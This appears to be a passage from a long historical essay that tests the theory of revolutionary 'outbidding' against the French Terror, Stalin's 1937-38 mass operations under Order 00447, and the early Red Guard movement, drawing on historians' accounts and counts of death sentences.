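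The next contest was about war. From October 1791 the journalist and deputy Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a leader of the future Girondins, urged an attack on Austria, both in the new Legislative Assembly and at the Jacobin Club. Gueniffey argues that the Girondins expected defeats, which they could blame on the king. To make war look unavoidable, they campaigned for emergency laws against nobles who had emigrated and priests who refused an oath to the constitution. The laws then served as proof of a conspiracy. Gueniffey writes that, in this sense, terror led to war. Brissot's bid soon succeeded. In March 1792 the king appointed ministers from Brissot's circle, and in April the Assembly declared war with only a handful of votes against.

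Robespierre opposed the war. He told the Jacobins that it would strengthen the court and the generals, that the most dangerous enemies were in France, and that nobody loves armed missionaries. He lost the argument and, for a while, much of his popularity. This is a problem for the outbidding theory, because the man who later came to symbolize the Terror had refused to match the most aggressive bid. He could be said to have outbid Brissot in suspicion, by treating the war itself as a plot, but if both calling for war and opposing it count as outbidding, the theory predicts very little. It needs a way to determine beforehand which position is more radical.

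Defeats followed, and on 10 August 1792 an insurrection overthrew the monarchy. In Gueniffey's view, the insurrection removed the last legal restraint, because it showed that a crowd could cancel a constitution by force and so no later government could rely on one.

The new assembly, the National Convention, took up the king's case that winter. Robespierre and the 25-year-old Louis Antoine de Saint-Just made the harshest bid, to kill him as an enemy without trial. The Convention insisted on a trial, and many Girondins wanted the voters to confirm its sentence. Each deputy had to give his vote aloud from the rostrum, before crowded galleries. The Convention chose death by 387 votes to 334. Robespierre's side, the Montagnards, could afterwards accuse those who had wanted a popular vote of trying to save a tyrant. But voting for death did not guarantee lasting safety. The king's cousin, who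 had renamed himself Philippe Égalité, voted for it and was guillotined in November 1793.

The Girondins also used the courts, persuading the Convention in April 1793 to send the journalist and deputy Jean-Paul Marat before the Revolutionary Tribunal. This weakened the immunity of all deputies, and the Tribunal acquitted him. On 2 June, National Guards and armed Parisians surrounded the Convention until it ordered the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies. Militants from the districts of Paris had made the harsher bid, but the Montagnards gained most from it. The expulsion also spread revolt to Bordeaux, Caen and other cities, so rivalry in Paris helped create some of the danger later used to justify the Terror.

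### Suspects and scrutinies

On 5 September 1793 a Paris crowd entered the Convention to demand bread and harsher measures against enemies. Twelve days later the deputies passed the Law of Suspects. It covered people whose conduct, contacts or words showed them to be "partisans of tyranny", and nobles who had not *constantly* demonstrated their attachment to the Revolution. In October Pierre-Gaspard Chaumette, a leading official of the Commune, the Paris city government, proposed a longer list of suspects that included people who had done nothing against liberty but nothing for it either. In practice this was a moving standard, because nobody could know how much enthusiasm was enough.

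The Convention met many of the militants' harsh demands, but not everyone who made them benefited. Jacques Roux, a priest who had demanded death for hoarders, was already in prison when the deputies imposed general price controls in September 1793. He killed himself the following February.

From late November the Jacobin Club examined its own members in "purifying scrutinies" (*scrutins épuratoires*). Members came to the rostrum one at a time to account for their conduct since 1789, and others could accuse or defend them before the club voted. The deputy Edmond Dubois-Crancé reportedly suggested asking each man what he had done that would get him hanged if the counter-revolution won. This was a shrewd test of commitment, because a man needed deeds to pass it, and those deeds gave him good reason to fear defeat. That fear alone might keep him supporting harsh measures.

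The known cases, however, don't show a simple race to be harshest. On 3 December members attacked Danton for becoming too moderate, and Robespierre defended him. On 12 December Robespierre attacked Anacharsis Cloots, a rich Prussian baron and militant atheist, and the club expelled him. In January the club voted to expel Camille Desmoulins, whose newspaper *Le Vieux Cordelier* was calling for clemency, but Robespierre persuaded it to reverse the vote. Members could still take more extreme positions, but by this time Robespierre's opinion often decided whether they gained anything by it.

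The audience also mattered. Jourdan compared Robespierre's speeches at the Jacobin club and the Convention, and found that he used more moderate language at the Convention. This is consistent with speakers adjusting their harshness to their listeners, though any experienced lawyer might do the same.

### Two factions that lost

Hébert's newspaper, *Le Père Duchesne*, demanded more executions and tougher economic controls, and his allies campaigned to close the churches. By Gueniffey's rule, they should have gained legitimacy. Robespierre thought religion was necessary to social order, and in December 1793 he described the government as steering between two reefs, moderation and excess. On 4 March 1794, speaking at the Cordeliers, another radical club, Hébert and his allies called for an insurrection. Parisians did not rise up, and the leading Hébertists were guillotined on 24 March. The prosecution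 presented their extremism as a disguise for a foreign plot. Danton and Desmoulins, who had asked for less terror, were guillotined on 5 April.

Gueniffey acknowledges that Robespierre had always avoided distancing himself from the extremists until then. In his account, Robespierre used Danton and Hébert against each other and so concentrated power in his own hands within a few weeks. This may have worked because Gueniffey's third condition, that power be vacant, no longer held. The Committee of Public Safety, the twelve-man executive to which Robespierre belonged, had a majority in the Convention and influence over the Tribunal, so it could punish people for going too far as well as for holding back. That would make the theory consistent with the events of March 1794, but it also implies that the outbidding should have slowed afterwards.

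### War, revolt and the counts of the dead

Historians who explain the violence by "circumstances" start with the danger France faced. Albert Mathiez, an early twentieth-century defender of Robespierre, observed that no country fighting a foreign and a civil war together had done without summary justice. He is quoted in an extract from Jean-Clément Martin in a Università di Trieste course reader, *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*. Martin denies that there was ever a "system of Terror" and prefers to speak of general civil war and a state of exception. In *The Furies* (2000), Arno Mayer argued that revolution and counter-revolution fed each other, in France as in Russia, with each side avenging what the other had done. On this view, escalation involves a contest with the enemy rather than with colleagues in the same club.

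The best evidence that circumstances drove the Terror is Donald Greer's 1935 study. He counted 16,594 death sentences by revolutionary courts between March 1793 and August 1794. *Rivoluzione Francese e Terrore. Il dibattito Storiografico* (Cralli, 2011) gives Greer's figures by region.

| Region | Death sentences | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| West | 8,674 | 52% |
| South-east | 3,258 | 20% |
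| Paris | 2,639 | 16% |
| North | 551 | 3% |
| South-west | 476 | 3% |
| South | 434 | 3% |
| East | 243 | 1% |
| Centre | 124 | 1% |
| Departments around Paris | 27 | under 1% |

The west had the Vendée rising, a rural royalist revolt, and the south-east had the revolts of Lyon and Toulon. Six departments had no death sentences, and another 31 had ten or fewer. Sedition was the charge in 72 percent of the cases where Greer could identify one. Death sentences matched rebellion closely but imperfectly. The Côte-d'Or, which was loyal to the Jacobins, had 28, while the Ardèche, where many people disliked the Revolution, had only 20.

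Greer also found that one decree, of 19 March 1793, led to more executions than all the other laws together. It outlawed armed rebels and ordered their death within 24 hours. The Convention, which still included the Girondins, passed it almost unanimously in response to the revolt in the Vendée, so the vote does not look like a contest between factions. Greer's count leaves out some 10,000 to 12,000 people whom soldiers and officials killed without trial. It also leaves out most of the dead of the Vendée, where the demographer Jacques Hussenet estimates that about 170,000 inhabitants died. Including these deaths would make the toll even more concentrated in the regions of civil war.

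The timing of the death sentences fits the circumstances view less well. The courts passed just over 200 in April 1793, then fewer than 100 in each of the next three months, when invasion and revolt threatened the Republic most. Death sentences peaked in December and January, after the army had retaken Lyon and was defeating the Vendéans. Courts in those two areas alone passed about 6,500 in the two months. Part of the delay arose because the government couldn't try rebels until it had captured them. But the timing means that most of the killing was punishment after a victory rather than emergency defence.

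In the regions of civil war, 93 percent of the sentences were for sedition, but at the Paris tribunal the largest category was counter-revolutionary opinions, at 37 percent, followed by conspiracy, at 25 percent. Rivals can easily compete in severity on such charges, because there is no agreed point at which an opinion becomes a crime. Outbidding is therefore more likely to explain the deaths of politicians and suspects in Paris than those of the peasants of the Vendée, who made up a much larger share of the dead.

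In an extract in the Trieste reader, Timothy Tackett writes that the severity of the Terror in a region depended partly on local factional rivalries. Gueniffey treats a vacuum of power as a condition for political outbidding, but an article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire reverses that order and blames outbidding, from 1790, for creating the vacuum.

### Fear among the politicians

Simonin describes newer studies that centre on emotions rather than on the war or the logic of revolution. Tackett's *The Coming of the Terror* (2015) uses letters and diaries to trace how fear, rumour and distrust grew among the political elite from 1789. He argues that by 1793 many of them saw state violence as almost inevitable and necessary. Real plots, and betrayals by the king and several generals, made the imaginary plots easier to believe.

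Marisa Linton's *Choosing Terror* (2013) deals more directly with outbidding. It describes a "politicians' terror" that the leaders inflicted on one another. A good revolutionary had to show authentic virtue, so opponents could use his friendships, dinners and private fortune as evidence of corruption. He couldn't prove his sincerity, but he could denounce a suspected friend to show that he was not an accomplice. But the politicians Linton describes also believed in the Revolution, and they had good reason to be afraid. Paul Barras, a deputy who survived, remarked that people sent others to the guillotine because they feared being sent there themselves.

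Linton later wrote *Terreur* with Michel Biard. According to Amis de Robespierre's *Michel Biard, Marisa Linton, Terreur*, Biard and Linton do not intend to revive the old "circumstances" thesis, although they reject the idea that Robespierre ran a system of terror. Fear doesn't wholly support either side of the dispute, because it can come from war and treason or from colleagues who might accuse you tomorrow. Fear of colleagues is part of what drives outbidding, since Lezay-Marnésia's loser also escalated to avoid suspicion.

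### Paris in June and July 1794

In the last two months before Robespierre's fall on 27 July 1794, the Paris tribunal passed about 1,500 death sentences, 57 percent of Greer's count for the city. Danger and rivalry between factions do not easily explain so many sentences in this period. The danger was receding, since the government had put down most of the revolts and the army won a major victory on 26 June at Fleurus, in what is now Belgium. The Hébertists and Dantonists were already dead, which left no organised factions to outbid.

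Some of the increase came from moving trials to Paris. A law of 16 April ordered suspects from all over France to be tried there, and in May the government closed most of the provincial tribunals. But the national total also rose in June and July, so the move cannot explain the whole increase.

The other immediate cause was the Law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794). Georges Couthon, Robespierre's ally on the Committee, proposed the law, which deprived defendants of counsel and left the Tribunal to choose between acquittal and death. Defenders of the circumstances view cite attempts in late May to kill Robespierre and his colleague Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, and the memory of Marat, whom Charlotte Corday had murdered the summer before. Claude Mazauric, who interprets the Terror as defensive, still calls the law a paradox, since France was fairly calm. Leaders can fear a danger after it has passed,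 but a historian who relies on this explanation needs evidence of what they feared, because the state of the war no longer explains the law.

Greer's figures strongly support the circumstances view, but he did not think that circumstances explained these weeks. He suggested that the government had lost its popular support and could rule only by force, and that a year of struggle had left its leaders too suspicious to notice that the Terror had achieved its purpose. Nobles, clergy and the wealthier middle class also became a larger share of the victims, making up 57 percent of those sentenced across France in June and July, compared with about a quarter earlier. Courts in five provincial towns still passed more than a third of the sentences in these months, and the government tended to send its more prominent prisoners to Paris, which explains some of the change. But most of the victims were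 not rivals for the leadership of the Revolution.

A defender of Gueniffey could point to continued rivalry inside the government, where Robespierre was threatening deputies such as Joseph Fouché, and his own colleagues on the committees distrusted him. But he was attacking Fouché for excessive violence in the provinces, which is the opposite of what a race to the most radical position would produce. He also stayed away from the Committee's meetings for most of the last month, while the executions continued. By this stage the Terror could continue without an advancing enemy or rivals competing to show zeal, because the prisons were full, officials had cases to process, and a law made conviction easy.

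The law failed as a bid for security. Gueniffey believes that Robespierre meant to use it eventually against opponents in the Convention, because it removed their remaining immunity. The day after it passed, deputies tried to restore their protection, but Robespierre and Couthon made them back down on 12 June. From then on, any deputy who had quarrelled with Robespierre had reason to fear he might be next, however loyal or severe he had been.

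## The Bolsheviks and the terror of 1937-1938

In early 1918 a group of Bolsheviks called for a revolutionary war, as Brissot had in 1792, but he had won the argument and they lost it. The new government had promised peace, and Germany was demanding much of the old empire's western territory in exchange. Nikolai Bukharin and the other Left Communists wanted to fight on, hoping that German workers would rise in support. Lenin wanted to sign because the Russian army had fallen apart. At a meeting of leading Bolsheviks on 21 January, 32 people voted for war, 16 for Leon Trotsky's plan to stop fighting without signing anything, and 15 for Lenin's peace.

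Unlike Burke's moderate, Lenin did not give way. When his opponents accused him of betraying the international revolution, he mocked them for the "revolutionary phrase", by which he meant slogans that nobody had the means to carry out. On 18 February the Germans resumed their advance and met almost no resistance. Five days later Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee voted 7 to 4, with 4 abstentions, to accept German terms that were now harsher.

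The German army had tested the Left Communists' claim within days, but no similar test can show who is most devoted to a revolution. Lenin also had more authority than anyone else in the party, and his opponents could lose without lasting harm. Bukharin resigned his posts in protest and was back among the leaders within months.

Eighteen years later, Bukharin's colleagues used the episode against him. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Attacks on Bukharin and Rykov* reproduces part of a Central Committee meeting of December 1936, at which a regional party secretary named Sarkisov claimed that Bukharin had once wanted to arrest Lenin. Bukharin replied that the Left SRs, a rival party that also opposed the peace, had suggested it and that he himself had told Lenin about it. Sarkisov then said that his own past as a Trotskyist had been a single gross error, while Bukharin's errors were systematic.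 That past gave Sarkisov an obvious reason to attack Bukharin, but the NKVD still shot him in 1937.

### From membership reviews to insufficient vigilance

The Bolsheviks' word for a purge, *chistka*, means a cleaning, and until the mid-1930s it referred to a review of the membership. Commissions questioned members one by one and expelled those they found passive, corrupt, careerist or religious. The review of 1921 removed about a quarter of the party. Others followed in 1929 and 1933, and Nikolai Yezhov, a rising party official, then ran two more that ended in September 1936. Expulsion could ruin a career but did not normally lead to prison. By the second half of 1937, when the party expelled some 97,000 people, expulsion often meant arrest, according to "The Great Terror", a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of Yezhov (2002).

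Officials also faced a newer charge, insufficient vigilance. On 25 September 1936 Stalin telegraphed the Politburo, the party's top committee, that Genrikh Yagoda had proved incapable of unmasking the Trotskyists and that his political police were four years behind. Yezhov replaced him the next day. Jansen and Petrov's earlier chapter, *State Security Chief*, shows that Yagoda had not ignored the supposed enemies. That same month he had sent Stalin testimony against Bukharin and Aleksei Rykov, who had led the party's right wing in the late 1920s.

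At a Central Committee meeting in February and March 1937, Stalin called some leading comrades careless, complacent and naive for helping foreign agents to rise. The committee complained that political prisons had resembled "involuntary rest homes". It approved the arrest of one of Yagoda's department heads for a "shameful failure" to fight the opposition. The police arrested Yagoda himself at the end of March.

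Vigilance meets Haynes's first condition because it has no upper limit. An official who had found a hundred enemies could not prove that none remained, and if somebody else found another, the official looked negligent or complicit.

### Harsh bids that Stalin turned down

In September 1936 Yezhov drafted a resolution on the Trotskyists that included a demand to execute several thousand of them summarily and exile thousands more to Yakutia, in north-eastern Siberia. According to Jansen and Petrov, Stalin deleted that demand and signed the rest. But a few days later the Politburo approved the conviction of 585 people on a list that Yezhov had submitted with the state prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky.

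The December 1936 meeting went much the same way. As Yezhov spoke, the future police chief Lavrenty Beria and others called out "swine" and "scum". Yezhov told them, "These swine must be strangled!" Jan Rudzutak, whom Stalin would expel six months later, interrupted to ask whether Yezhov had found yet another conspiratorial centre. But Stalin conceded at the end that nothing directly linked Bukharin and Rykov to a terrorist group, and the committee postponed its decision.

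At the February-March meeting Yezhov demanded that the party expel both men, put them on trial and have them shot. A commission took up the question. Its minutes, which historians published after the Soviet archives opened, record the positions of 20 people. Six wanted a trial and a death sentence, among them Yezhov, General Yakir, and Budennyi, who would add his own abuse to the ballot on Tukhachevsky in May. Eight, including Nikita Khrushchev and Pavel Postyshev, wanted a trial without a death sentence. Stalin proposed to expel the accused and refer their case to the NKVD, and five people supported him.

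Of the other 19 members, 14 had asked for something formally harsher than Stalin did. All of them then voted for his proposal. It was still harsh, since the police arrested Bukharin and Rykov on the spot and shot them a year later, after a show trial. But a member who asked for the harshest punishment to please Stalin had guessed his position wrong. Asking for it brought no obvious protection later, either. The regime eventually killed three of the six who had asked for death, three of the eight who had asked for a trial without it, and one of the five who had sided with Stalin. These groups are too small to show which position was safest.

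Stalin could also go much further than his subordinates suggested. In April 1937 Yezhov wrote to him about habitual criminals who returned to crime after leaving the camps, and proposed keeping prisoners who had not reformed in a camp for up to three more years. By July Stalin had decided to have many such people shot.

### Order 00447 and the requests for higher limits

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional party and police chiefs to register all the criminals and former kulaks who had come home after serving their terms. Kulaks were peasants whom the regime had classed as rich and deported in the early 1930s. Each region had five days to report how many of the returnees to shoot and how many to imprison or exile. It also had to name a troika, a three-man panel that would pass sentence without a trial. Its members were usually the regional police chief, party secretary and prosecutor.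 From Moscow province, Khrushchev reported 8,500 people to shoot and 32,805 to imprison or exile.

The police chiefs came to Moscow on 16 July to discuss their figures. No transcript survives, and Jansen and Petrov rely partly on what two of the chiefs told interrogators in 1939, after their own arrests. Sergei Mironov, from Western Siberia, recalled that Yezhov had threatened chiefs who showed "operational inertness" and had several arrested. Aleksandr Uspensky, from Orenburg, recalled that the chiefs "tried to surpass each other" with gigantic numbers. Neither witness is fully reliable. Uspensky spoke of people already under arrest, although the meeting was about future arrests, and two of the regional chiefs whom Yezhov had supposedly singled out were promoted that autumn. But the police did arrest other regional chiefs that month, so those at the meeting had reason to be afraid even if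 Mironov exaggerated.

Yezhov signed Order 00447 on 30 July, and the Politburo approved it the next day. He divided the victims into two categories. Those in the first would be shot, and those in the second would be sent to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each of 64 republics and provinces received a limit for each category, and the labour camps received a limit of 10,000 executions of their own prisoners. The limits totalled 75,950 executions and 193,000 imprisonments. Police teams would collect incriminating material, make the arrests, investigate "in a simplified procedure" and pass the files to the troika, which never saw the accused. The operation was to start on 5 August in most regions and last four months.

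At this stage Moscow was mostly cutting the numbers the regions submitted. It reduced Khrushchev's total from about 41,300 to 35,000. Mironov had reported nearly 11,000 people to shoot in Western Siberia, and Yezhov allowed 5,000.

The economist Paul Gregory translates much of the order in a chapter also called *The Great Terror*. Yezhov forbade regional chiefs to exceed their limits on their own authority, but he invited them to send him "petitions justifying the request" if circumstances called for more. The limits therefore only looked fixed, and a chief who kept to his original number had to wonder how far his neighbours had asked to raise theirs.

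Regional officials asked for large increases in their limits. Omsk started with a limit of 1,000 executions, which Stalin raised to 8,000. On 10 December its police chief reported that the troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and he asked Yezhov to approve the 50 who exceeded his latest limit. In Gorky region, the party secretary was Yuly Kaganovich, a brother of Stalin's colleague Lazar. Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* translates a coded telegram he sent Stalin on 4 February 1938, which begins, "The work of the troika is completed." The region had used up its limit by sentencing 9,600 people, but it had registered up to 9,000 more, so Kaganovich requested another 3,000 executions, another 2,000 imprisonments and a deadline of 20 March.

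Moscow encouraged such requests. In October 1937 Yezhov told the new police chief in Smolensk that he could have whatever limits he needed, and that it was "better too far than not far enough". On 31 January 1938 the Politburo allowed 48,000 more executions and 9,200 more imprisonments. These were spread over 22 republics and regions, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*.

By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death. They had imprisoned or exiled about twice as many people as Yezhov first planned and condemned five times as many to death. The share of death sentences rose from 28 percent in the original limits to 50 percent in the final count.

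### How many people the order killed

Gregory gives a much higher figure, 681,000 people shot "under this decree". This almost exactly matches the Soviet interior ministry's 1953 count of 681,692 death sentences in 1937 and 1938, but the ministry counted every political case, not only those under Order 00447. The NKVD's accounts, which Jansen and Petrov reproduce, break down the death sentences from October 1936 to 1 November 1938.

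| Who passed the sentences | Death sentences |
|---|---|
| Troikas under Order 00447 | 386,798 |
| Moscow officials, in the "national operations" | 172,830 |
| Special troikas, in the last weeks of the national operations | 63,921 |
| Military Collegium of the Supreme Court | 25,355 |
| Military tribunals and regional courts | 19,401 |
| Total | 668,305 |

So about 387,000 is the right figure for the order, and Gregory's number covers the whole terror. That number is probably too low. More recent work, which the historian Oleg Khlevniuk (2015) cites in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, puts the total at about 740,000.

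In the national operations the police arrested Poles, Germans, Latvians and others whom they suspected of links with foreign states. Regional chiefs faced no limits on how many people they could arrest. Of those sentenced, 74 percent received the death penalty, compared with 50 percent under Order 00447, which did set limits. This suggests that even movable limits held the killing back somewhat. But the regime thought of the victims of the national operations as spies, so it might have killed a larger share of them anyway.

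### Who drove the numbers up

Gregory attributes the many requests for higher limits to fear. He writes that regional leaders took Yezhov's invitation as a hint, and concluded that a chief who did not ask for more would look guilty of "bureaucratic inertia" or even of being a class enemy. Mironov's account of the July meeting fits this explanation, as does Gregory's contrast with the economy, where factory managers rarely asked for higher targets. A manager with a higher target had to find the extra steel, whereas the harm from a higher limit fell on the police chief's victims.

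Some officials enjoyed competing with other provinces. One policeman recalled that when his colleagues in Western Siberia heard that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies, the mood "reached ecstasy". The police chief in Tomsk urged his men on "because our Urals colleagues are well ahead of us" (quoted in Graziosi 2008, *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs*, a review of Werth's book on the terror). Local officials in Mao's China later competed over grain in a similar way.

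J. Arch Getty, an American historian, gives the regions a larger role. As Khlevniuk, his fiercest critic, summarises the argument, regional party secretaries pressed Stalin to drop his plan for contested elections in December 1937 and to let them destroy their potential opponents before the vote. They feared losing because the constitution of 1936 had given the vote back to former kulaks and priests. The main evidence for this pressure is that the Politburo approved a troika for Western Siberia on 28 June, four days before it wrote to all the regions.

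Khlevniuk answers that the secretaries could not pressure Stalin. By July 1937 Stalin had removed 24 of the 58 first secretaries, and the police had arrested and shot most of them. He removed eleven more that month and almost all the rest by the end of the year. In Western Siberia, Yezhov's deputy had told Mironov on 2 June to investigate an underground network of rebels, so the region's request began with an instruction from Moscow.

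The fear of the elections was real, however. Jansen and Petrov quote the head of the Kazakh government warning in June 1937 that mullahs and Trotskyists were preparing for them. They also note that the operation was due to end just before the vote, and that Stalin later credited the repression with the elections' success. This shows only that the secretaries and Stalin had the same worry. Khlevniuk's figures make it very hard to believe that the secretaries dictated policy. The figures are compatible with Gregory's explanation, because a secretary who had seen nearly half his colleagues disappear had good reason to ask for a higher limit.

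Khlevniuk sees the terror as a series of campaigns that Stalin started, steered and stopped. He argues that Stalin acted largely from fear of war, believing that hidden enemies would help an invader, as a "fifth column" was supposedly doing in the Spanish Civil War. Getty objects that no threatening international event came shortly before or after the decision of July 1937. Khlevniuk lists several from the previous year, including the war in Spain and the pact between Germany and Japan, and adds Japan's attack on China. That attack began on 7 July, five days after the Politburo's instruction, so it cannot explain the decision. Fear of war explains the choice of Poles and Germans as victims well, but it explains less well the decision in Omsk to shoot eleven times as many people as planned.

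Khlevniuk also rejects the idea that ordinary people drove the killing by denouncing one another. Researchers who studied police files in the Tomsk archive found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. The police worked from their own card indexes and from names they tortured out of prisoners.

The additions to the limits give a rough measure of how far regional demand exceeded Moscow's original plan. The original limits totalled 268,950 people. At the regions' request, the Politburo added 183,750 places, and Yezhov approved about 300,000 more, probably with Stalin's spoken consent. This brought the total to roughly 753,000, about 2 percent less than the number of people the troikas sentenced. Almost two-thirds of the authorised total therefore came from regional requests, but the regions seldom took more than Moscow allowed.

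This fits the judgement in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (Ellman, 2010) that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate, role". In Ellman's account, they influenced the choice of targets, the size of the limits and the extensions of the deadline. *Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott, 2002) also gives most weight to the centre, but warns that the choice of archive may affect the answer, because central records may show a leadership in control while regional records may show confused officials hurrying to keep up.

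So competition among officials probably explains much of the growth in the numbers, but not why the operation began or whom the police targeted. The people harmed by this competition were also mostly outside the party. Party members and candidates made up only 7 percent of those the regime repressed in 1937 and 10 percent in 1938.

### Punishment for going too far

Postyshev had good reason to fear looking soft. In early 1937 he lost his posts in Ukraine, partly because party leaders in Moscow thought he had overlooked Trotskyists there, and weeks later he was among those who opposed a death sentence for Bukharin. Stalin moved him to Kuibyshev, where he dissolved some 30 district party committees, claiming they were full of enemies, and expelled members in large numbers. When his colleagues questioned him at a Central Committee meeting in January 1938, he insisted that the people he had removed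 really were enemies. They removed him from the Politburo, and the police soon arrested him and shot him in 1939.

In February Andrei Andreev, a Politburo member, reported to Stalin on the province. According to Jansen and Petrov, he found that local party leaders had ordered many arbitrary arrests and that the NKVD had put up "a certain resistance". The summer before, Mironov had complained that Robert Eikhe, the party secretary in Western Siberia, was ordering the arrest of party members, usually without evidence against them. Yezhov told Mironov to comply.

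The Central Committee's resolution of January 1938 clearly describes outbidding. It condemned careerists who expelled others to win promotion, or to protect themselves against a charge of insufficient vigilance. The committee's members had an interest in blaming local careerists for a panic that Moscow had started, but Postyshev's record matches the description well. The change of line covered only the party, so an official could now get into trouble for expelling too many Communists as well as for shooting too few former kulaks. Less than two weeks later, the Politburo approved the 48,000 additional executions under Order 00447.

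Yezhov's fall is harder to interpret. According to Jansen and Petrov's *Apogee*, he became a candidate member of the Politburo in October 1937 at Stalin's suggestion. Beria replaced him in November 1938, and in January 1939 a commission that included Beria accused him of encouraging arbitrary arrests and mass beatings. But Yezhov had sent Stalin the interrogation records of important prisoners, and Stalin had returned one of his reports on the arrest of Poles with the comment "Very good!" Gregory reasonably calls him a scapegoat. According to Getty and Naumov in *Epilog som prolog*, the charges at his trial included treason, spying and planning to murder Stalin, much like those he had brought against others. He was shot in February 1940. Few of his subordinates were punished for what they had done. Gregory counts 937 arrests of NKVD employees when the search for scapegoats began, but thinks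 most of them suffered for their ties to disgraced superiors.

Under Stalin a harsh bid raised the standard for others only if he accepted it, so officials competed to guess what he wanted. Yagoda fell from power for doing too little and Postyshev for doing too much, and Yezhov made both mistakes within eight months. Stalin greatly increased the killing by inviting bids and granting most of them, but he could also stop inviting them. According to the Hoover Institution's *What the 'Great Terror' Taught Autocrats*, he ended the terror with a single telegram on 17 November 1938. The mass operations stopped within days. If rivalry among the police chiefs had been enough to keep the operations going, some chiefs should have continued them for fear of looking soft.

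## The Red Guards, 1966-1968

Stalin stopped the mass operations with one telegram. In 1968, Mao Zedong repeatedly told the Red Guards at Qinghua University in Beijing to stop fighting each other, but they continued until he sent workers and soldiers onto the campus. Both sides defied him while claiming to be his most faithful followers, so a wish to please him can't be the whole reason they fought.

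The movement had started two years earlier with a large handwritten wall poster. On 25 May 1966 Nie Yuanzi, a party secretary in Beijing University's philosophy department, and six colleagues used it to accuse the university's leaders of misdirecting the Cultural Revolution. According to Education About Asia, radicals at the top of the party had told them to do it. Four days later, pupils from senior officials' families formed a Red Guard group at a secondary school attached to Qinghua. National radio broadcast Nie's poster on 1 June, and students across the country began attacking the leaders of their own schools in the same words.

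### Guessing which side was loyal

The state assigned graduates to jobs they would probably keep for life, and a serious political error could cancel out years of good marks. In early June the party sent work teams of outside officials to take over the schools and run the search for disloyal staff. Students had to decide whether to support these teams, whose aims differed.

In *Ambiguity and Choice in Political Movements*, the sociologist Walder (2006) reconstructed events at 22 universities and institutes, which had 71 percent of Beijing's university students. The work team defended the school's party leaders until the end of July at only two of these schools. It ended up purging the whole leadership at 13, and at the rest it protected some officials and attacked others. The team at Beijing University judged only 53 of 694 officials to be fully reliable. At ten schools the first team initially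 protected the leaders, but within a week or two it either changed its mind or was replaced by a harsher team. A student who had defended the party secretary in early June might hear a work team call him an enemy of the people by the end of the month.

Students who asked officials for guidance could still be punished. *Passion, Reflection, and Survival* (Zheng, 2006) describes Wang Fan, a first-year student at Qinghua who wrote one of the early posters against its leaders. He and his friends called a plan for a separate women's canteen a revisionist crime because they couldn't yet find anything worse. The work team made him a leader in his class. When he began to doubt the team, he asked at a government office who had sent it, and officials told him that Mao had. He apologised to the team, which promptly branded him a counter-revolutionary and locked him up. Kuai Dafu, a peasant's son who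 had openly criticised the team, was already locked up.

Mao had the work teams withdrawn at the end of July, and the party then condemned them for suppressing the students. The students who had cooperated with the teams now controlled the schools, but they had supported a policy that Mao rejected. His decision vindicated the students who had opposed the teams, but many of them still had accusations on file that could ruin their careers. By August the two groups had become rival Red Guard factions, the "majority" and the "minority".

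### Posters, bloodlines and house raids

Putting up a poster was an easy way to signal commitment, and the writer could change position overnight. On 3 June some ten thousand posters reportedly went up at Qinghua in defence of its party leadership, written by student officials on instructions from above. The next day President Liu Shaoqi's daughter and a marshal's son, whose parents had told them what was coming, denounced the head of the university. A day later the head criticised himself and organised posters against his own leadership. Anyone who wanted to look more committed than the other poster-writers would have to do something other than write posters.

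Family origin was much harder to fake. A couplet popular among the first Red Guards, known as the "bloodline" slogan, called a hero's son a fine fellow and a reactionary's son a bastard. According to *Student Attacks Against Teachers* (Wang, 2001), only the children of veteran officials, soldiers, revolutionary martyrs, factory workers or poorer peasants could join. In the central districts of Beijing, about one pupil in five became a Red Guard.

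The bloodline rule was a fixed standard, since nobody could change their family background by being more zealous. But it only decided who could compete, and members could still try to outdo one another. Outsiders envied them the chance. One former pupil, whose father the party had labelled a rightist in 1957, told Wang that she felt sorry for herself because she was not allowed to search enemies' homes.

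Red Guards searched more than 114,000 homes in Beijing in the month after 18 August and drove 77,000 people from their homes. These figures are from Walder's *Fractured Rebellion* (2009), as reported in Gittings's review, *In Case You Missed It* (2010). The Red Guards were looking for foreign currency, books, paintings and other evidence of "bourgeois ideology". Unger (2007), in *The Cultural Revolution at the Grass Roots*, argues that pupils from "red" families also used the raids to lower the standing of their middle-class rivals, who owned similar things and could only come along to watch.

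### August 1966

On 5 August pupils at a girls' school in Beijing beat their vice-principal, Bian Zhongyun, with nail-studded clubs and scalded her with boiling water. She lost consciousness after three hours and was the first educator in the city to be killed by students. Wang collected accounts from 96 schools across China and found attacks on teachers at all of them. Students at these schools killed 27 educators, 21 of them in Beijing. The schools are not a random sample, but when Wang asked internet users in 1994 to name a school without such violence, nobody did.

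By late August 1966, Beijing's Red Guards had moved from the schools into the streets, where they killed former shopkeepers, landlords and other supposed class enemies. The official death toll for the city in August and September is 1,772. The China Project's *Mao's Cultural Revolution turns deadly* (2023) also gives this figure. An unpublished official document that Wang cites lists 1,335 deaths in the week from 26 August to 1 September. If both counts cover the same deaths, about three-quarters of them occurred in that week.

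In June the authorities had tried to restrain the students. After a day of beatings at Beijing University on 18 June, the work team there intervened, and Liu Shaoqi had its report sent to all schools as a warning against violence. All the killings that Wang found came after the teams had left. On 28 July Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, told a group of high-school Red Guards that the leadership did not call for beatings, but that "beating people is no big deal". A few weeks later, Mao heard about violence at a mass meeting and commented that Beijing was "too civilized", according to ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds*.

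Red Guard leaders from Bian's school reported her death to the city's party leadership that evening. The authorities did nothing to stop further attacks, and on 18 August one of those leaders, Song Binbin, presented Mao with a Red Guard armband at a rally of a million people. On 22 August the Central Committee approved an order barring the police from acting against the students. This removed the main penalty for going too far. Holding back had also become riskier, because the party had just condemned the work teams for restraining students.

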